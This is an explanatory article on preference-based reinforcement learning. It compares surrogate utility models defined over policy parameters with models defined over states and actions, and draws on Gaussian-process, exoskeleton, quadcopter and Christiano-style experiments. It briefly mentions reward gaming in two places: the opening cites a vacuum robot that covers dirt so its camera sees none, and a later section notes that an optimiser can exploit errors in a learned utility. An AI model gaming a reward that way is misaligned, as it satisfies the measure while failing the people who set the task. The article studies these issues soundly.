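# Where to define a learned preference model: over states and actions or over policy parameters

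## What does it mean to choose the space of a preference model?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches an agent a sequential task through comparisons. An expert, usually a person, says which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and the agent uses the answers to find behaviour that the expert would like more. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead needs somebody to write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes how this goes wrong. A vacuum robot that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up, and the designer of a cancer treatment has to assign an arbitrary finite number to a patient's death.

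Most preference-based methods show the expert only some of the candidate behaviours. They then fit a surrogate model, a learned stand-in for the expert's judgement, and use it to assess the rest. Choosing the space of the model means choosing the surrogate's input. This can be the policy parameters, which are the numbers that fix how the agent acts (the weights of a neural network, for example), or the record of the agent's states and actions.

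### The setting and the loop

At each time step the agent is in a state s, such as the position and speed of a cart, and takes an action a, such as a push to the left. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a); these probabilities make up the dynamics. A policy π_θ(a | s), with parameter vector θ, gives the action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The agent receives no reward. Instead, because experts make mistakes, Wirth and colleagues use a probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the expert prefers the first trajectory to the second.

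*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents an early version of the learning loop, built for small robots. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. The software refits the surrogate to all the rankings so far, then searches for a new policy that scores well on the surrogate and differs from the policies already shown. That policy becomes the next demonstration. In one test, a neural network with 121 weights had to steer a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors through a maze, so θ was a vector of 121 numbers.

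The expert's answers are the hardest part of this loop to get. Somebody has to watch each demonstration (2,000 time steps in the maze), and comparing it with the best run so far yields at most one bit. A robot or a simulator can generate trajectories mostly unattended, so Wirth and colleagues focus on minimising expert queries. In the maze experiment, a surrogate reduced the average number of demonstrations the robot needed to reach the exit from 140, when the expert judged every candidate, to 39.

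Even so, twenty error-free yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰, or about a million, hypotheses about what the expert wants, and there are vastly more possible functions of 121 continuous variables. The surrogate's predictions about untried behaviour therefore come mostly from the assumptions built into its input and its form.

### From parameters to a judgement

Several steps lie between a parameter vector and the expert's answer:

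θ → policy π_θ → distribution over trajectories P_θ(τ) → sampled trajectory τ → judgement

The probability of a trajectory is a product. If μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, then

P_θ(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The parameters enter only through the policy factor. The dynamics supply the rest, and the agent often does not know them.

A surrogate can attach to this chain at three points. A parameter-space model f(θ) sits at the beginning and gives a number to the parameter vector itself. A trajectory utility U(τ) sits at the end and scores a whole run. A state-action model u(s, a) also sits at the end but scores single steps. Two identities connect them:

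U(τ) = Σₜ u(sₜ, aₜ)

J(θ) = E[U(τ)], with τ drawn from P_θ.

The first line is an assumption that, to the expert, a run is worth the sum of what its steps are worth. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later terms by a discount factor, but every preference method of this kind in the 2017 survey omits it, on the grounds that an expert comparing two finished runs should not have to think about decay. The second line defines J(θ) as the average utility of the runs that the policy produces, which a parameter-space model would ideally reproduce.

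A further formula turns utilities into predicted answers. The usual choice, as Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp U(τ₁) / (exp U(τ₁) + exp U(τ₂)).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's utility changes no prediction, so preference data cannot determine that constant.

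The space a preference model is defined over determines how a new candidate can be assessed. f(θ) scores the parameter vector directly, while U and u require trajectories, which means running the policy, simulating it, or working out its effects from a model of the dynamics. Wirth and colleagues describe how, in 2015, Kupcsik and colleagues taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person. The surrogate took the policy parameters as input, so the search for better parameters needed no extra handovers. However, f depends on the dynamics as well as the expert's preferences. If the robot gets a heavier gripper, the same θ produces different motion and the old f no longer applies, while a score on steps may still apply.

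When f takes only the policy parameters θ as input, that input also differs from what the expert judges, which is a run of the policy. Suppose policy A always earns utility 3, while policy B earns 4 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four, an average of 2.4. An error-free expert who sees one run of each prefers B 60 per cent of the time. A model fitted to those answers with θ as its only input will rank B above A, although A has the higher J. A trajectory model can give B's failed runs their own low score. However, error-free comparisons determine only the order of the three outcomes, so the size of the differences between them has to be inferred from something else, such as how often a fallible expert errs on each pair. The problem doesn't arise when both policy and environment are deterministic, because every run of a policy is then the same.

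### Why the translation runs one way

Let N_θ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during a run. Combining the two identities gives

J(θ) = Σ N_θ(s, a) · u(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The policy and the dynamics determine N_θ, so u determines the value of every θ, including parameter vectors that nobody has tried. It also determines the value of policies from a different class, such as a larger network. Akrour and colleagues count this independence from the designer's choice of parameterisation among the advantages of their 2011 surrogate.

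Knowing f(θ) for every θ does not determine the scores of individual states and actions. For example, consider a two-step task where the only action in the first step is "go", and in the second step the policy picks "right" with probability θ and "left" otherwise. If f(θ) = 1 + θ, the scores for "go", "left" and "right" could be 1, 0 and 1, or they could be 0, 1 and 2. Both sets give every policy in this task the same value, but they can give different values if the task changes. If the agent could repeat "go", each repetition would add 1 under the first set and nothing under the second. f also contains no information about the scores of states that no policy in the class reaches.

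Sometimes no u fits. Let the agent face the same state twice and choose "right" with probability θ each time, and let the expert like variety, so that a run has utility 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. Then J(θ) = 2θ(1 − θ), which peaks at one half. Any additive score gives

J(θ) = 2[θ · u(right) + (1 − θ) · u(left)],

a straight line in θ. The only way to make one half optimal is to score both actions equally, and then every policy is optimal, the degenerate solution that Akrour and colleagues mention for constant rewards. A parameter-space model has no trouble with this expert. Neither does a trajectory model without the additive assumption. The state-action model recovers only if the designer enlarges the state to include the previous choice.

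The condition that fails here is the Markov property, which requires the current state to contain everything relevant to what comes next. The survey warns that a preference can easily violate it when the expert knows more about the situation than the state description contains. The survey also notes that u need not equal the expert's true standard, as long as both lead to the same optimal policy. In the variety example, u cannot meet even this weaker requirement, except through the solution that makes every policy optimal.

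### Time shares are step scores in disguise

The surrogate in the 2011 robot work took as input a behavioural representation, a vector that describes what a policy does, rather than θ or single state-action pairs. At each time step the software joined the robot's sensor readings and motor values into one vector x. It stored x as a new reference point whenever x lay further than a set distance ε from all existing ones. It then represented a run of H steps as a histogram whose i-th entry hᵢ is the fraction of steps with x within ε of reference point i. The surrogate was a weighted sum of these entries.

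Writing out the fractions shows what kind of model this is:

U(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ(τ) = (1/H) Σₜ g(xₜ),

where g(x) is the sum of the weights wᵢ of all reference points within ε of x. The score of the run is the average of a score per step. Since x contains both what the robot sensed and what it did, g is a state-action model with coarse inputs, and the weights learned from rankings of whole runs double as valuations of particular situations. The coarseness has a cost. In the maze, all places far from a wall looked alike to the infrared sensors, so g had to give them the same score when the robot behaved in the same way.

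In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) do the same algebra in reverse. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, and rewrite its discounted sum of state scores as one linear score on the whole trajectory.

An average and a sum rank runs identically when all runs have the same length, as they did in the maze. When lengths vary, the two rankings can differ, and Wirth and colleagues note for this reason that time shares are not strictly state features. In the mountain-car problem, one of the tests for APRIL, a run ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, and faster runs are better. Summing a penalty of 1 per step separates a run of 100 steps from a run of 1,000, but averaging it gives both runs −1. APRIL still learned the task in about 15 rankings, presumably because fast and slow runs also divide their time differently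 among situations. The APRIL paper mentions discounted cumulative time as an alternative to time shares.

The weights also differ from the "value" of a state in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the total reward expected from that state onward. A high wᵢ means that, among the runs seen so far, time spent in situation i distinguished the better ones from the worse ones. Akrour and colleagues point out that this weight can rise early in training and fall later, once every demonstration handles the situation well.

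### What the expert compares, what the model reads, what the optimiser searches

Descriptions of a method as working "in parameter space" or "in trajectory space" often conflate three choices: what the expert compares, what the surrogate takes as input, and which variables the optimiser changes to find a better policy. In nearly all the work discussed here, the expert compares trajectories, because people can judge motion but not a list of weights. This leaves the other two choices open.

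*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) names two of these spaces. The optimiser searches a "solution space" of programs or policies, while the user sees points in a "demonstration space", which the utility function scores. The paper's experiments use the same kind of trajectory utility with quite different optimisers. In a grid world of 25 states, the optimiser was policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving its action in each state. For balancing a simulated bicycle, it was an evolutionary algorithm that varied the 210 weights of a neural network.

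| Task | Expert compares | Surrogate's input | Optimiser searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze robot, Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | runs of 2,000 steps | time shares over sensor and motor readings | 121 network weights |
| Grid world, Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | runs of 300 steps | time spent in each state | the action for each state |
| Bottle handover, as described by Wirth and colleagues | handovers by a robot arm | policy parameters and a description of the task | policy parameters |

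The maze robot is the case most likely to mislead, because its optimiser searched over network weights while its surrogate took only behaviour as input. The 2011 work defines the surrogate this way on the grounds that distance between weight vectors reveals little about how policies act. This made the search harder. The surrogate was not a function of θ, so the optimiser could not follow its gradient, and an evolutionary search had to run each candidate to obtain its histogram before scoring it.

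### The survey's three families

Wirth and colleagues classify methods by what they learn. Some methods learn a policy from the preferences without a surrogate. Wilson and colleagues (2012) kept a probability distribution over parameter vectors and favoured those whose runs lie close to the preferred trajectories. Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked policies by how often their runs were preferred, which takes many queries because each answer only helps compare the two policies that produced the runs.

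Other methods learn a preference relation, a model C(a ≻ a′ | s) that predicts which of two actions the expert would favour in a given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) trained one classifier for each pair of actions and chose the action with the most votes.

The largest family of methods learns a utility function, which assigns each alternative a number. The agent can then score new trajectories without asking the expert again, but it may act on errors in the estimate. This approach also assumes that the expert can compare any two trajectories. An expert who values both speed and safety, but has not settled how much of one to give up for the other, may find some pairs incomparable, and a single number then misrepresents the preference.

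These families do not correspond to the choice of input. The utility family includes both the handover robot's f(θ) and the neural network over states and actions that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, while Wilson's method works with θ and has no utility function. The survey's finer division within the utility family comes closer to matching the choice of input: some utilities score a whole run, some the immediate step, and some a state by its expected long-term outcome. The last kind looks like a state-action model but depends on the dynamics and on a particular optimal policy, so it lacks the independence that makes u(s, a) portable. Abdelkareem and colleagues keep the three families in their 2024 review but concentrate on policies and utilities. The neural methods they cover mostly follow Christiano and colleagues, in whose method the expert compares short trajectory segments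 and a segment's utility is the sum of the network's outputs for its steps.

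## How is a utility function learned over policy parameters?

The bottle-handover robot in the previous section used a parameter-space model, f(θ). The standard choice for f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to fit one to pairwise comparisons. Their method takes a set of items, each described by a vector, and a list of pairs in which somebody preferred one item to the other. One of their examples is a driver choosing between routes. Although the method was not developed for policies, using policies as the items and their parameters as the vectors gives a parameter-space model.

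### From answers to utilities

The construction starts with a prior, which describes what f might look like before anybody has compared anything. It treats the utilities of any finite set of policies as jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Fixing the mean costs nothing, because only differences in utility matter. A kernel k(θ, θ′) supplies the covariance between the utilities of two policies. The usual one is

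k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two vectors and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If it is 0.9, evidence that θ is good counts almost as strongly in favour of θ′. If it is close to 0, the evidence doesn't carry over.

A likelihood then connects the utilities to the expert's answers. Chu and Ghahramani begin with an expert who always picks the policy with the higher utility, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the two utilities. The probability of an answer becomes

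P(θ₁ ≻ θ₂) = Φ((f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a gap of σ gives 76 per cent. This probit formula behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model. As Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) note in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, replacing the Gaussian noise with Gumbel noise leads to a logistic formula instead.

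Because θ is the only input, σ has to account for random variation between runs as well as misjudgement. The formula uses the same σ for every policy, however much a policy's behaviour varies from run to run.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the answers. The product is no longer Gaussian. A single answer is enough to break the Gaussian form, as *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains, and the closed formulas of ordinary Gaussian-process regression go with it. Chu and Ghahramani therefore look for the most probable utilities, which minimise

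S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f.

Here zₖ is the quantity inside Φ for the k-th answer, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the policies compared so far. The first term grows when the utilities fit the answers poorly, and the second grows when the utilities are improbable under the prior, such as when neighbouring policies have very different values. S is convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. Laplace's method then approximates the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on that minimum, whose spread depends on the curvature of S there.

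For example, suppose θ₁ beats θ₂ in the only comparison so far, the kernel between them is about zero, and σ = 1. The most probable utilities of θ₁ and θ₂ are then 0.36 and −0.36. If an untested policy θ₃ has a kernel value of 0.51 with θ₁ and zero with θ₂, its estimated utility is 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The model gives θ₃ a 54 per cent chance of beating a policy unrelated to either.

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) proves that the true posterior is a skew Gaussian process, and argues that Laplace's method usually approximates it very poorly. The size of the error depends on how noisy the expert's answers are. In the example above, Laplace's method gives θ₁ a 65 per cent chance of winning a second comparison with θ₂, and the exact figure is 67 per cent. With a nearly error-free expert (σ = 0.1), Laplace's method gives 72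 per cent and the exact figure is 96 per cent, so the approximation gives a reliable expert's answer too little weight. The exoskeleton and controller studies described below nevertheless use Laplace's method.

### What the model does without

The software stores which parameter vectors the expert compared and which one they preferred. It doesn't need a reward that adds up over time, so it can represent the expert who liked variety. It doesn't need features that describe states, which helps when the expert judges something the sensors don't measure, such as comfort. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics either, because scoring a new θ involves only kernel values.

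The drawback is that the model relies entirely on the kernel to generalise. The kernel assumes that nearby parameter vectors have similar utility, and if that is wrong, the model will be wrong about policies the expert hasn't seen. A designer can also compute the kernel from behaviour instead of from θ, but this makes the method less simple.

The framework can relax some assumptions about the expert. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) includes models for people who cannot tell two close options apart and for people with several conflicting utilities. The second kind would suit an expert who has not decided how to trade speed against safety.

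### From a preference model to a search method

Bayesian optimisation finds the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far, uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next input, measures it and refits. In 2007, Brochu and colleagues used a preference model in this kind of loop to help people choose the look of computer graphics. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave the approach its present name. Earlier methods for learning from pairwise comparisons, or "duels", worked with a discrete set of options. González and colleagues modelled the probability of winning a duel with a Gaussian process, so each answer also informs the estimates for neighbouring options, and they report needing far fewer comparisons to find the optimum.

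Research continues on the acquisition criterion, the rule that selects the next comparison. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula for one criterion that researchers had considered intractable with comparisons.

### The kernel in 121 dimensions

The kernel between two random parameter vectors shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. If ℓ = 1 and each parameter is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 2/3, so the squared distance in d dimensions averages 2d/3. At that distance the kernel equals exp(−d/3).

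| Parameters | A policy of this size | Mean squared distance | Kernel at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | timings of a drone's backflip | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 6 | an exoskeleton's gait | 4 | 0.14 |
| 33 | linear controller for a simulated hopper | 22 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 102 | linear controller for a simulated walker | 68 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 121 | neural network of the maze robot | 81 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

In two dimensions, one answer changes the estimate for a typical other policy about half as much as the estimate for a policy that was compared. With 121 parameters, it has practically no effect on other policies, and θ₃ in the earlier example would get an estimate of about 10⁻¹⁸. Drawing more vectors doesn't help much, because distances between random vectors vary little relative to their average in high dimensions. The squared distance has a standard deviation of about 9 here, so even a pair five standard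 deviations closer than average has a kernel value of only about 10⁻⁸. K is then almost the identity matrix, and the model can reproduce the answers it has, but its predictions for two new random policies are no better than chance.

### Longer scales, lines and small steps

The calculation assumes a fixed length scale and scattered points, and a designer can change either.

If ℓ grows in proportion to √d, the kernel at the average distance stays the same. For example, ℓ = √(d/2) keeps it at 0.51. With 121 weights, ℓ is then about 7.8, almost four times the full range of a weight, and moving a single weight from one end of its range to the other lowers the kernel only to 0.97. Such a model suits a policy whose quality depends a little on each of many weights, but it suits a network poorly if reversing the sign of one weight makes the robot turn the wrong way.

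Chu and Ghahramani describe a more flexible kernel with a separate scale for each coordinate. The software learns these scales by maximising the probability of the observed answers. A policy with 121 weights would require 122 settings, one scale per weight plus the noise level. The few dozen demonstrations in the maze experiment would be far too few to estimate them reliably.

Another approach is to search along lines. It was developed to reduce the computation required by CoSpar, an algorithm that Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. CoSpar computes the posterior at every point on a grid over the parameter space. With ten values for each of six parameters, the grid has a million points and the covariance matrix has a million rows. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton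 Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found CoSpar inconveniently slow with four parameters and intractable with five or more. Their replacement, LineCoSpar, draws a random line through the policy that currently looks best. It computes the posterior only at points on that line and at policies already in the data, so the time per step hardly depends on the number of parameters.

In simulation, LineCoSpar found good values faster than CoSpar on a three-parameter benchmark function and also worked on a six-parameter one. On randomly generated six-parameter functions, it needed about 20 steps when the simulated user could also suggest improvements. As written in the paper, those random functions are linear in the parameters, so they are probably simpler than a real person's preferences. LineCoSpar used a length scale of 0.15 in every dimension, so its results don't show whether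 longer scales would help.

Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, survey other subspace methods for preferences, which project the parameters onto a few directions. These methods assume that the expert's preferences depend on only a few combinations of parameters. The paper's own methods drop that assumption and search near a good policy instead. One of them, TuRPBO, searches a box around the best policy so far, doubling the box's width after a series of wins and halving it after a series of losses. Others compare policies near the current one, use the fitted f to estimate the direction in which f increases, and take a step that way. Staying close avoids the problem in the table because the method, rather than the number of parameters, sets the distance between policies. With ℓ = 0.5, two policies 0.2 apart have a kernel value of 0.92 whether there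 are two parameters or 102.

The tests included two simulated robots, a hopper with 33 policy parameters and a walker with 102. A program stood in for the expert and compared noisy rewards. On the walker, after 1,020 runs, TuRPBO's best policy earned a reward of 275 on average, against 113 for evenly spread sampling and 122 for qEUBO, which searches the whole space using the same type of Gaussian process. On the hopper, after 330 runs, the averages were 768 for TuRPBO, 360 for evenly spread sampling and 629 for qEUBO. Results varied widely over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 300 for both TuRPBO and qEUBO on the hopper.

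These results fit the kernel calculation fairly well. The experimenters capped the length scale at 0.5 with parameters running from 0 to 1, equivalent to ℓ = 1 in the table. Under that cap, a whole-space search of the walker's parameters would start with almost no correlation between policies, and qEUBO did little better there than spread-out sampling. It did clearly better on the hopper, presumably because an optimiser gathers its points around promising policies. The benchmark does not show how a whole-space search would do if its length scale grew with dimension.

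Local search also needs a decent starting policy. Each run on the robots began from the best of many random policies (510 for the walker). Without this selection, the gradient-based methods did worse than random search, and TuRPBO's final result on the hopper was no better than random search. A human expert would need about seven hours to watch 1,020 runs at 25 seconds each.

### Gaits chosen by the person wearing them

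The experiments with real people involve far fewer parameters. Three used Atalante, an exoskeleton with twelve motorised joints that supports a person's legs and walks for them. Its designers can compute stable gaits in advance, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how comfortable they feel. Software therefore selects gaits by parameters such as step length, and the wearer compares them.

In the first CoSpar experiment, three people tuned a single parameter, step length. After a trial, the wearer could say whether it was better or worse than the one before, and could also ask for a longer or shorter step, which the software recorded as another comparison. After 20 trials, each wearer ranked three gaits without knowing which was which. The algorithm found similar but distinct step lengths for the three wearers, and Tucker and colleagues report that CoSpar consistently found gaits that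 its users preferred. With only one parameter and three people, the experiment tests feasibility more than how well the model generalises.

LineCoSpar was tested on up to six gait parameters (step length, duration, width and height, and pelvis roll and pitch) with six able-bodied users. In an analysis of the preferred gaits, most users' choices agreed with a measure of dynamic stability, while one user's agreed better with static stability. Because the model learns a separate utility function f for each person, it can accommodate this difference without anyone specifying it in advance.

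Both algorithms concentrate their trials near the best gait, so they learn little about the rest of the space. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the whole utility function, except for gaits so unpleasant that the wearer would never want to repeat them. Four parameters gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each of three non-disabled users tried 30 for training and another 10 for validation, without knowing when validation began. They rated every gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one, so the experiment did not test comparisons alone.

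Most of the validation predictions were within one category of the user's rating. This is a lenient standard, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it for every "bad", "neutral" and "good" rating. According to the fitted functions, all three users disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but their preferences for step length and duration differed. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as very noisy, and the training trials covered less than 2 per cent of the gaits.

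The kernel assumes that nearby parameter vectors have similar utility, and this is easy to satisfy in all of these studies. Step length and pelvis roll describe the motion that the wearer feels, so two nearby parameter vectors almost always produce similar walks. If the parameters were the weights of a neural network, nearby vectors might not produce similar behavior.

### Controllers that can crash

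Parameters that set a controller's timing or gain are a little less directly related to what the expert sees. In their 2026 work on crash feedback, Menn and colleagues used an algorithm called CrashPBO to tune such parameters on three real machines. The user compares each new run with the best one so far and can also report a crash, which includes any behaviour the user wants to rule out. The software then records the crashed run as losing to every successful run, so one crash report adds ten comparisons if there have been ten successes. In simulations where about half of the parameter space counted as crashing, the share of crashed runs fell from 30 to 11 per cent, and final performance was slightly better.

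On the first machine, a small quadcopter, three lab members each spent 15 trials tuning two timings of a backflip. All three began from the same starting point, but one ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes, and a crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one. On a self-balancing unicycle robot, a user tuned four parameters of the steering and balance control in 20 runs per task. Because the best run was hard to remember, the user sometimes had to repeat it, so only 15 of the 20 runs produced a decision. Neither experiment tested the final choice blind, and the quadcopter users came from the lab that developed the method.

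The experimenters compared CrashPBO with other methods on the third machine, a motor-driven pendulum that has to swing itself upright. Over 20 runs with three parameters, the swing-up failed 4 times with CrashPBO, 8 times with the same method without crash reports, and 9 times with random search. Sessions with human feedback took about 15 minutes, compared with 5 for random search. The experimenters then added a 5-gram weight to the pendulum and repeated the whole search, which led to 6, 8 and 12 failures, respectively. As with the handover robot's heavier gripper, an f learned on the lighter pendulum may not hold for the heavier one.

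## How is a utility function learned over states and actions?

In the pendulum experiment, a 5-gram weight made a new search necessary because f reflected both the user's preferences and the machine's dynamics. A state-action model is meant to separate the two. It scores single steps, and the method later used to find a good policy accounts for the dynamics.

The expert still compares whole runs or clips, so the fitting procedure has to infer the value of each step. It gives every step a provisional score and adds the scores along each trajectory. It then converts the difference between two totals into a predicted probability that the expert prefers one trajectory to the other, and adjusts the scores until the predictions match the expert's answers.

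### Fitting a linear model

In a linear model, the score of a step is

u(s, a) = w · φ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is a vector of features, such as speed or distance to a wall, and w contains one weight per feature. The utility of a run is then U(τ) = w · ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) is the sum of the feature vectors along the run. Time shares work the same way, with an average in place of the sum.

For example, suppose a robot is always in one of three situations: touching a wall, turning, or moving freely. Run A has time shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and run B has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With weights (−1, 0, 1),

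U(A) = −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6

U(B) = −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.9 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.9), or about 0.71, that the expert prefers B.

To fit the weights, the software minimises a loss that is large when the expert's answers were improbable. The logistic loss for one answer is

−ln P = ln(1 + e^−d),

where d is the utility of the run that the expert chose minus the utility of the other run. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by η(1 − P)(ψ⁺ − ψ⁻), where η is a step size, P is the probability the model gave to the actual answer, and ψ⁺ and ψ⁻ are the features of the chosen and the rejected run. If the expert chooses B and η = 1, the weights become roughly (−1.14, 0.03, 1.12), and the predicted probability rises from 0.71 to 0.74. If the expert chooses A, the weights move in the opposite direction and about two and a half times as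 far, because the model had considered that answer unlikely.

The ranking support vector machine (SVM), which Akrour and colleagues used in their robot work, has a hinge loss instead: max(0, 1 − d). This loss is zero once the chosen run wins by a margin of at least 1. A second term penalises long weight vectors, so the method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy the margins. The logistic loss needs a similar penalty when the expert never contradicts the model, because larger weights would otherwise always fit slightly better.

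The losses differ most in how they treat an answer that contradicts all the others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. This replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which caps the loss from any single answer.

| Utility gap in favour of the expert's choice | Logistic loss | Logistic loss with 10% random answers | Hinge loss |
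|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| −0.9 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
| −10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 11 |

A single accidental wrong choice on an obvious pair can therefore badly distort a hinge or plain logistic fit. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found noise to be the most substantial problem with human preferences. Abdelkareem and colleagues review a benchmark that tested two neural methods with a simulated expert, and both performed well only when the expert made no errors.

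### What one answer reveals about other policies

Suppose the expert has never seen policies C and D, which divide their time among the three situations in shares of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Before the expert compares A and B, the model's estimate for D is 1.4 higher than for C. After the expert chooses B and the weights are updated as described above, the difference is about 1.58. The answer about A and B changes the estimates for C and D because all four policies visit the same situations.

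The distance between the policies' parameter vectors doesn't affect this. C and D could be neural networks with 121 weights each, a case where the parameter-space model with a short length scale learned practically nothing from other policies' comparisons. But if both runs spend the same share of time in a situation, the state-action model can't learn about it unless its features overlap with those of other situations.

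### The neural version

Linear models need good features, and designers used to choose these by hand. Christiano and colleagues replaced w · φ(s, a) with a neural network that takes the agent's observation and action and outputs a score. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The software adds up the network's outputs along each clip, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the sums, and updates the network's weights by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

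They also had raters compare pairs of short clips, whereas earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had used whole trajectories. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to answer. If a rater called two clips equally good, the target probability was one half. If the rater called them incomparable, the software discarded the pair. This approach used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time.

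On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human answers came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although it was less stable. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent learned substantially on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robotics tasks. With 900 answers collected in under an hour, the method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.

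These experiments also compared people's answers with those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, the human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. One exception was the four-legged Ant robot, where human answers worked better, apparently because people were told to prefer clips of the robot standing upright.

### From scores to a policy

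To choose actions well using a fitted u, the agent has to add up scores over future steps, because the action with the highest immediate score can be a bad choice. Suppose the robot can drive freely into a dead end for one step, scoring 1, and then spend ten steps against the wall, scoring −1 each time, for a total of −9. Turning first scores 0 but opens a long free path, so its total is higher.

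If the dynamics are known and the states are few, a planner can find a policy that maximizes total utility u by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Otherwise the agent has to try actions and learn from what happens, with u in place of the reward. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) noted in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that preference methods for continuous control still needed a known or estimated model of the dynamics, and built a method that did not. Dueling Posterior Sampling instead learns the dynamics and the utilities together.

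The extra stage takes computing time and many runs of the environment. In the Atari experiments, training took about a day and cost around $25 in 2017, while five hours of human answers at the US minimum wage cost about $36. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. The extra runs are worthwhile in a simulator, but on a physical robot, where a crash can break parts and take time to repair, the parameter-space model has an advantage because it can score a new θ without a run. The optimiser can also exploit errors in u, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting answers while the policy trained.

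### Which steps earned the preference?

One answer about two runs puts only one constraint on the weights. In the robot example, the weights (−1, 0, 1), which describe an expert who dislikes walls and likes free movement, predict B with probability 0.71. The weights (0, 9, 0), which describe an expert who likes turning and cares about nothing else, give the same probability, since B spends 0.1 more of its time turning and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. The expert judges a whole run, so the software has to infer which parts of the run were responsible for that judgment. This is called the credit assignment problem.

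Further comparisons can show which weights are right if the situations vary independently. With weights (−1, 0, 1), the expert should prefer D to C about 80 per cent of the time. With (0, 9, 0), the expert should choose each equally often, because both spend a tenth of their time turning. If two situations always occur in the same proportion, the expert's answers can't determine their separate weights, however many comparisons are made. This ambiguity does no harm until the optimiser finds a policy that visits one situation without the other.

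Shorter clips narrow down which states and actions could explain the expert's preference, but they give the expert less to judge by. In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames than with clips. Longer clips were more helpful than shorter ones, though less helpful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand any situation, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

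Comparing clips is also difficult because they usually start in different states. The rater may prefer a clip because the robot acted well or because it began in a better position. Wirth and colleagues wrote in their survey that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between different starting states. Christiano and colleagues report that their method worked on such comparisons in practice. Both statements can be true if the network learns which positions people like and the agent then benefits from seeking them out, but this isn't guaranteed.

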